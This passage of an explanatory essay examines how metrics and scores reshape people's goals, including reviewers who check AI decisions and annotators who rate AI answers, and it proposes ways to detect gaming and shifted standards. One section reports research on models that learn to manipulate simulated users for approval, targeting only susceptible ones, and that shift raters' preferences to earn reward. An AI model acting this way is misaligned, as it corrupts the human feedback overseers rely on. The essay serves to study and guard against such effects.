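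The study shows that well-meaning people will alter a record when a score controls something they care about. A reviewer whose own job depends on the score has an additional reason to do so, though the study can't be used to estimate how many would. The comparison between caseworkers and scored reviewers is imperfect, because a CANS score describes a child, and the study doesn't report that the agency judged caseworkers by it.

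It is also unclear how common the practice is. According to *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024), earlier research found that caseworkers often adjust the inputs to suit their needs. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena and Sage (2022) compared scores from a different risk tool with caseworkers' written notes and found large discrepancies. But this doesn't prove that anyone altered the scores, because notes can include things the form has no box for.

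Child-welfare workers also disagree with algorithms openly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how hotline staff in Allegheny County see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations after the county introduced it. But a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. People can therefore work with an algorithm every day and still use their own judgment, at least when their employer doesn't penalize them for it.

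### Less time for each decision

Even reviewers who are free to disagree with a score may not have time to check it. One of naviHealth's case managers had 40 patients in one week and told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to do everything correctly. A child welfare supervisor quoted in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) doubted that busy staff would think of putting in extra effort until they were submitting CANS scores due the next day. Neither account shows that a score caused the overload.

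The evidence from software is closer to showing this. He and colleagues studied a company that told its engineers to merge twice as many code changes. Reviews then became less thorough, though without visible harm. Reviewers may have missed problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to repair.

AI developers also measure annotators, the people who rate AI answers to help train models. In September 2025 the Guardian reported, in *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, that one contract worker's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, and that she began to question the quality of her work. This is one person's account, but a short limit could plausibly affect ratings, because an annotator can notice in seconds that an answer is fluent and confident, while checking its facts may take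 the whole 15 minutes.

Developers may also judge annotators by how often they agree with other people. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) chose annotators partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers' rankings. This is a reasonable way to screen out careless people, and it rewards agreement with humans instead of with the model under test. But if those humans relied on AI for their own answers, agreeing with them could become more like agreeing with the model. An annotator who noticed a mistake that everyone else's AI assistant had missed would then look unreliable.

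### How AI could change what its raters value

So far, the reviewers have mostly known what a good decision looks like but had reasons not to insist on it. Over time, AI systems might change the reviewers' idea of a good decision. This would matter most in training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what those raters prefer. The ratings are an independent check only if the raters' standards come from somewhere other than the model.

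The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related concern in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading someone, but much less well for helping someone find out what is true, because nobody can quickly check whether that succeeded. As AI makes people better at achieving measurable goals, Christiano expects those goals to shape more of society, and human reasoning to have increasing trouble competing with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error. He presents this as a future scenario and doesn't claim to have observed it.

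Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If an AI system can influence those preferences, it can earn a higher reward either by serving the existing ones better or by shifting them toward something easier to satisfy.

Suppose an annotator gives 6 points out of 10 to careful answers that admit uncertainty, and 5 to brisk, confident ones. Her employer then introduces an AI tool that scores her ratings and writes her monthly summaries praising her for rewarding clarity. After a year, she gives brisk answers 8 points. If a model switches from careful to brisk answers, its score now rises from 6 to 8, even though its answers have dropped from 6 to 5 by her original standard.

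She might also have learned something during the year and be right to prefer the brisk answers now. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. They find that each either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious. The walker who comes to like reaching 10,000 steps for its own sake presents the same difficulty.

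Some experimental evidence suggests that training on feedback can reward influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to win approval through manipulation. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. However, manipulating simulated users into approving is different from changing what a real person values over several months.

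The first step of the annotator's story, in which AI feedback changes her standard, is still conjecture. Sharma and colleagues found conversations with the potential for value judgment distortion, but no study has followed annotators to see whether their standards shift toward an AI tool's. The later steps are less speculative, since an annotator whose standard had changed would apply the new one in her ratings, and developers do train models on annotators' ratings.

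Developers usually collect ratings from many people, which protects against one person's odd taste. It would protect much less if most annotators used the same few AI tools and those tools moved everyone's standards in the same direction. The ratings would agree closely, and a developer might take that agreement as a sign of quality.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Two other problems can produce the same behavior without any score. Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's suggestion too much weight. Skill loss happens when people get worse at decisions they rarely make unaided. A reviewer who approves 99 percent of an AI's decisions could have either problem, or she could be protecting her score.

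The difference should become visible if the employer drops the target. A reviewer who was protecting her score will probably start to override more decisions at once. A reviewer with automation bias will keep deferring to the AI, but she may still find the errors if she has to judge each case before seeing its answer. A reviewer who has lost the skill will miss errors even then. A reviewer whose standard has changed may notice the same things as before but no longer consider them mistakes.

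Someone who stops looking for errors because of a target gets less practice at finding them, so a score could plausibly also lead to skill loss over time. But not all deference to AI comes from scores, and removing them would do little for a reviewer who simply trusts the computer too much.

### Scores that reward finding errors

Employers still have reason to measure reviewers. Otherwise, they can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, and the careful one gets no credit for the extra hours. The agreement target in the 1,000-decision example does harm because it rewards the wrong behavior.

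An employer could instead plant known errors among the real cases and score reviewers on how many they catch. If reviewers can't tell the planted errors from the real ones, the easiest way to improve the score is to look harder for errors of every kind. This meets Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition that no easier activity should produce the same result as the desired effort. If the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewer who caught 30 errors out of 50 would score about 60 percent, and the one who approved everything would score zero.

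The score would also have to count correct decisions that reviewers override, because otherwise they could score well by rejecting everything, which would catch every planted error. Employers can also add measures that they don't control. For example, naviHealth could have judged its case managers partly by how many of their patients returned to the hospital and how many denials were successfully appealed. A case manager who asked for ten more days for a sick patient would then have had a number to support her request.

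Such measures give reviewers a reason to disagree, and they can reveal when a workload is too heavy for careful checking. They do less to preserve an independent standard, because somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an error. That is easy to decide for a wrong dose or a broken line of code, but much harder for an answer that is fluent, accurate and slightly manipulative. If the employer uses an AI model to write the planted errors, reviewers who try to raise their scores will learn to judge mistakes by that model's standard.

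## How could a shift toward scores be detected?

A walker who records over 10,000 steps every day may be getting healthier, but she may also have given up swimming or be shaking her phone to raise the count. Her step count looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Researchers have fairly good methods for detecting gaming and effort diversion. Goal replacement is harder to detect, and the methods for it are mostly untried on scores about oneself.

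| Method | What the investigator does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching | Compares the number of results at a target with the number expected there | People aiming for the target, honestly or not |
| Held-out measure | Tracks the same goal with a measure people can't see | Gaming or effort diversion, depending on the measure |
| Content check | Examines what lies behind a count | Gaming |
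| Withdrawal | Removes or relaxes the reward, then the score | Gaming, effort diversion and hints of goal replacement |
| Conflict choice | Makes people choose between the score and the goal | Goal replacement |
| Private ranking | Asks people what they want before, during and after use | Goal replacement that people can report |
| Altered score | Changes the number on display | How far beliefs and behavior follow the number |
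| Planted errors | Adds known mistakes to a reviewer's cases | Reviewers who miss errors or let them pass |
| Blind re-review | Has someone judge cases again without seeing the earlier verdict | Missed errors and shifting standards |

### Counting people at the target

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees sets a target of 200 AI queries a month. At totals some way from the target, such as 180 or 220, about 10 people finish the month on each number. Without a target, about 10 people would probably finish on exactly 200 too. If 120 people do, the excess is

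120 − 10 = 110 people, or 11 percent of the workforce.

The comparison should leave out totals very close to 200, because the target can affect those too. Someone who aims for 200 may overshoot to 203, and people who would have stopped at 195 may keep going, which leaves a dip just below the target. The estimate of 10 can be rough when the spike is this large, since an expected count of 20 would still leave an excess of 100. But in a team of 30, one person on exactly 200 would not be evidence of a shift.

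Some people may also hit the target exactly for unrelated reasons. For example, a script that sends 10 queries on each of 20 working days produces a total of 200. The totals alone can't separate these people from those who respond to the threshold, a problem that *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) examines. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) develops one solution, which is to compare the totals with those from another group or an earlier period with a different threshold. If totals don't cluster at 200 in a branch with a target of 100, the script is probably not the explanation. The Chinese company's branches provided this kind of comparison when they lowered their quotas at different times.

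The calculation doesn't show which 110 of the 120 people responded to the target or whether they cheated. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014), a study of nearly 9.8 million marathon finishing times, found that runners' times cluster at round numbers such as four hours. The clusters come from planning and from extra effort near the finish, not from prizes or qualifying times, so these runners responded to a target while still running the full distance.

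Bunching can even accompany a large benefit that can't be detected from the targeted measure alone. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used bunching methods to study a policy that strongly pressured English emergency departments to treat patients within four hours. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, but doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that the target distorted medical decisions, but deaths fell by 14 percent, probably because of the shorter waits.

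Looking for bunching is also of little use when a score has no threshold, as with a written summary of someone's AI habits. The garden in the Bloom exercise app does have a threshold, at 100 percent of the week's plan.

### Using a measure the person can't see

A held-out measure is a second measure of the same goal that an investigator starts recording before anyone sees the score. The people being scored can't see it and aren't paid or judged by it. A second reading of the same activity, like the sealed motion sensor in the TRIPPA trial, can help reveal gaming. To reveal effort diversion, the measure has to cover something the score leaves out. If someone gives up a weekly swim to get more steps, a test of general fitness might pick up the loss, but another step counter would not.

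Suppose a call center uses an AI model to score how warm its agents sound, and keeps a private record of how many customers call back within a week about the same problem. After the agents start seeing their scores, the average rises from 70 to 80. If repeat calls fall from 20 percent to 16, the agents have probably become better at the job. If repeat calls rise to 24 percent, the agents may be spending effort on their tone that they used to spend on fixing the problem. A faulty product could also cause more repeat calls, so the company needs a comparison group of agents who can't see their scores. If repeat calls stay at 20 percent, the company can't tell whether the agents have learned to say "perfect" more often or have become kinder without solving more problems.

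The held-out measure also has to track the goal well. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI coding agents, points out that clinical statisticians have long asked whether an easy early measurement can substitute for the outcome that matters, and have often found that it can't. The paper uses a test from psychology, in which a new measure is worth adding only if it improves on predictions made from the measures already available. It then checks the agents' scores against an outcome that nobody involved in the scoring can see.

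The call center could run the same test on its warmth score by checking whether the score helps predict repeat calls after accounting for each call's length and topic. If the score helped before the agents saw it but not afterward, it has probably lost information in the way Goodhart described.

### Reading what lies behind a count

A content check sorts the activity that a count measures into useful and useless. The investigator first defines the categories and has several people label a random sample. An AI classifier then labels the same sample, and it labels the rest only if its labels agree well with theirs.

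Gong and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.815 between their classifier and the majority of three human readers. Kappa is more informative than the raw rate of agreement. If 90 percent of queries are about work, a classifier that labels every query as work will agree with people 90 percent of the time, but its kappa will be 0. The researchers also withheld the date of each query and the target in force from the classifier, so it couldn't favor queries from after the quota fell.

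Almog and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a grader of picture captions. When they asked it to grade three criteria at once, it sometimes gave several of them the same grade and justification. They solved this by asking about each criterion separately.

Even an accurate classifier can be unfair to individuals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 queries are padding, and the classifier flags all 20 along with 5 percent of the 980 honest ones. Then 49 of the 69 flagged queries are honest. A company can correct for this when it estimates total padding, but it shouldn't discipline anyone because of a single flag.

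Content checks miss padding that looks like work. They also miss most diverted effort, because a salesperson's queries don't show the customer visit she skipped.

### Taking the reward away, then the score

A withdrawal test involves removing or relaxing the pressure to score well and seeing which behaviors stop. Gaming should stop quickly, as much of it did when the Chinese company halved its quota. Diverted effort should return over time to what people did before, so the walker should go back to swimming.

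An investigator can test for goal replacement by removing the reward but leaving the score available, perhaps after a 30-second wait. People who still wait for the score every day, and still change their plans to raise it, may have come to care about the score itself. If the investigator then removes the score too, anyone who keeps walking probably has a habit or has found that they like walking.

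People who happen to lose a reward might serve as a natural test. *Put your money where your feet are* (de Buisonjé, Brosig and colleagues, 2023) analyzed data from 72,974 users of StepBet, an app in which people stake their own money, usually $40, on meeting step goals for about six weeks. The app sets each person's goals from up to 90 days of earlier step counts, which also give researchers a baseline from before the bet. It normally keeps recording steps after people miss a goal and lose their money. Those who failed averaged 398 fewer steps a day over the whole challenge than at baseline.

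This could mean losing the money discouraged people, but a bad knee or a busy month could have caused both the failure and the drop in steps. The average also includes days before people failed. A company or researcher can avoid these problems by randomly choosing who loses the reward and when.

### Making people choose between the score and the goal

In a conflict choice, a person has to give up some of the goal to get a higher score. For example, someone who says she tracks her steps to be happier might have to choose between dinner with a friend and a walk that completes her daily total. The choice should be real and private, and nobody should reward either option. The surrogation experiment about a city water plant set savings against water quality, but it paid some participants for the savings.

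*Medium Maximization* (Hsee, 2003) tested how people choose when they earn something whose only value is what they can exchange it for. According to AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, a summary of the paper, one group of students could work for six minutes to get vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and vanilla. Another group had the same options, except that six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and pistachio.

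The points led people to work longer for a less popular flavor, although the points had no other use. But the students had only just been introduced to the points and had hardly had time to grow attached to them. People seem to be drawn to the bigger number as soon as they see it. To detect goal replacement, an investigator therefore has to offer similar choices before and after months of use, both to people with the score and to people without it. Suppose the share who choose the walk over the dinner rises from 20 to 35 percent among people with a step counter, and from 20 to 22 percent among people without one. The step counter then accounts for about 13 percentage points of the rise.

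The wording of the options can also affect the result. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments in which people chose between options that were better in different ways. ACSH's *When We Count, We Change What Counts* describes one about charities. In that experiment, 56.7 percent of people chose the charity that did better on accountability when the accountability rating appeared as a number, but only 41.4 percent did when the rating for culture and community was the number instead. Numbers had less influence when they were hard to compare and among people who were less comfortable with arithmetic. An investigator who describes the walk as "2,300 steps" and the dinner as "pleasant" therefore makes people more likely to choose the walk.

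### Asking people what they want

Before a person first sees the score, an investigator can ask her to divide 100 points among her aims. She might give 50 to having energy for her children, 30 to long-term health, 15 to enjoyment and 5 to reaching her daily target. On an ordinary rating scale she could call all four very important, but a fixed total forces her to rank them. She repeats the exercise while she is using the tool and after she no longer has it. Her employer and the tool should never have access to her answers, or she may write what she thinks is expected of her.

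*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) shows why the timing matters. In this experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or advocate any values.

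The people who talked with a chatbot shifted toward personal values, mainly those about their own success, relative to values that concern other people. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, but the shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. A researcher who asked about goals only at the end of an AI conversation could therefore mistake a temporary change in emphasis for a lasting change in values.

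Other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which five-minute chats with a deliberately persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgments for two weeks, and another in which the effects of a 30-minute exercise on values were still detectable after four weeks. A follow-up should therefore wait at least a month. Asking users whether the AI influenced them or how much they liked it isn't enough, since participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict who shifted. Because answering questions about values can itself change them, a careful study would also include some people who answer only at the end.

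Private rankings miss what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but apply them differently. Adding a choice between unlabeled options could help detect it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 250 people used sliders to set how much weight a social media feed should give to different values. They then saw the resulting feed next to their usual one, without labels, and tried to pick the one that matched their values. In a test for goal replacement, the walker could compare two unlabeled plans for next week, one that fits her ranking and one that maximizes her steps, and choose the one she would rather follow. If her ranking stays the same for six months but she starts to choose the step-maximizing plan, her stated values no longer guide her choices as they did.

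### Changing the number on the display

An investigator can also change the displayed score while the facts stay the same. Someone who slept well and feels rested might see a sleep score of 60 instead of 80. If she then says that she slept badly, the score has influenced her beliefs. If she still says that she feels rested but cancels an evening with friends to raise the score, that suggests goal replacement. The investigator should ask how she feels before showing her the number, because seeing it may change her answer.

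False scores can harm people, as the low step counts in the trial by Zahrt and colleagues may have. Participants should at least consent beforehand to seeing some numbers that may be wrong, and learn the truth soon afterward. Nobody should alter figures that affect a person's pay or medical care.

A version without deception would often be enough. Sleep scores have no single correct formula, so a company could randomly give some users a score that puts more weight on regular bedtimes and others one that puts more weight on hours of sleep, and tell each group how its score is calculated. If the first group starts to leave parties early and the second starts to sleep late on Sundays, the scores have changed their behavior.

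### Checking the people who check AI

The reviewer in the earlier example caught 30 of 50 wrong AI decisions, but her employer wouldn't normally know that there were 50. The employer can estimate the total by planting errors. Suppose she catches 60 of 100 planted errors over several months. If they are as hard to spot as the real ones, she catches about 60% of the real ones too. The 30 she corrected would then come from a total of about 30 / 0.6 = 50, so she missed about 20.

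A small test gives an imprecise estimate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. An employer can notice a moderate decline sooner by pooling results across a team. The employer also has to remove every planted error before it takes effect, because a test case about a nursing-home stay could otherwise end a real patient's care.

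In a blind re-review, a second person judges a random sample of the first reviewer's cases without seeing her decisions or the AI's recommendations. The sample has to include cases she approved, since these contain the errors she missed. The second person should come from outside the team, because colleagues who work toward the same target or use the same AI tools may make the same mistakes.

A reviewer can also judge her old cases again, with the dates and verdicts removed. If she now approves answers that she rejected a year ago, her standard has probably changed, though she may instead have been careless one of those times. Giving her some cases twice in the same week would show how much her verdicts normally vary.

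Neither method can fully show why she let an error through. The employer could have an independent researcher ask her for a second, confidential verdict that doesn't count toward her score. If she approves a discharge officially but tells the researcher that the patient needs more care, she still has her own standard and is protecting her score. If she approves it both times, she has either missed the problem or stopped seeing it as one. Showing her the evidence and asking again would help show which.

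### A trial of AI reflection tools

To test whether the scores in an AI reflection tool change people's goals, a trial could randomly assign users to three arms. The first would get scores and talk with an AI about their data. The second would have only the conversations, and the AI would never give them a score or rating. The third would get neither. All three would wear the same device with its display hidden, so the researchers would have equal data on everyone.

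Comparing the first two arms would show what the scores add to the conversation, and comparing the second and third would show what the conversation does without scores. The third arm is as important as the group with no assessor in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues, because people's goals also change when no tool is involved. A fourth arm with scores but no conversation would show whether the scores have the same effect alone, but it would make the trial larger.

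Every participant would rank their goals and make a few real choices between conflicting goals before the trial, at six weeks, and at three months. The researchers would then switch off the tools and repeat the measurements at least a month later. They should schedule the measurements on days without an AI conversation, because the shift faded quickly in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. They would also need a held-out measure of the goal each person named at the start, such as a fitness test or a partner's report of their mood.

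A lasting change might be small, so the trial should be able to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If people's answers on the 100-point division typically vary by 15 points, this would be a difference of 3 points. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each arm therefore needs about 390 people, so a three-arm trial needs nearly 1,200. By the same formula, the smallest difference that the Bloom trial, with groups of 26 and 28 people, had an 80 percent chance of detecting was about 0.76 standard deviations.

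If a quarter of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 520 people for each arm instead of 392. Testing both main comparisons at a stricter 2.5 percent level, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 percent, raises the requirement from 392 to about 475. Adjusting for people's first answers reduces it from 392 to about 200 if first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7.

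Even if the average change is near zero, people could have changed in opposite directions. A tool might lead some people to care more about their score and remind others why they started exercising. The researchers should therefore report how many people changed a lot in each direction and compare those numbers with the third arm's.

### When the check becomes part of the problem

People can also game the detector. If call-center agents learn that their employer counts repeat calls, they may ask customers to wait eight days before calling back. A better detector may only lead to new tricks, as it did with some participants in the experiment by Saeb and colleagues. An employer can slow this down by occasionally changing the held-out measure and by using the results to judge the score instead of the staff. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recommends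 a mix of public and private evaluation for a similar problem, where organizations that train a shared AI model might game the tests of their contributions.

Safeguards can also prompt people to think about gaming a task. Almog and colleagues decided not to block participants from pasting text into their captions, partly because of this risk.

Most of these methods also reduce people's privacy to some extent. The study of the Chinese quota was possible because the company stored the full text of every query. StepBet monitors its players for suspicious step counts and may ask them for more data from their phone or tracker. Kim and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that strong privacy protection can make harmful manipulation harder to detect. For workplace scores, a reasonable compromise is for outside researchers to examine a random sample and report only totals. The private rankings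 need even more protection, because an employer who could read them would know which staff care least about the company's targets, and staff would soon stop answering honestly.

### Growth or distortion?

A change of goals may also be an improvement. Suppose a man starts using an AI health coach to lose weight, and a year later puts most of his points on keeping regular hours. He says he is glad about the change. This is some evidence that it was an improvement, but he might say the same if the coach had talked him into it.

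His reasons would be more informative. He may have noticed that he is less irritable after sleeping regular hours, and his wife may agree. If he can say only that his score has gone up, there is more cause for concern. It also helps to see whether he still adjusts the goal when something else matters more, such as by staying late at his sister's wedding without worrying about the number. If he leaves before the speeches, the score may have begun to take priority over the rest of his life.

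The investigator could also show him how the change came about, including his original ranking and the coach's messages from the months in between, and then ask again. People sometimes drop a goal once they see that they picked it up from repeated prompting. The investigator could also ask him at the start which changes he would welcome and which he would want a warning about, then compare his answers with the changes that occur. Those answers shouldn't overrule his later views, though, since he knew less when he gave them.

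The randomized sleep formulas offer a harder test. If people whose score rewards regular bedtimes come to value regularity, and people whose score rewards long nights come to value length, the formulas probably supplied those values, even if people hold them sincerely and are sure they found them for themselves. Some of those values might still be good. If the man sleeps better, still sees his friends and wants to keep his regular hours after learning this, he has no obvious reason to give them up.
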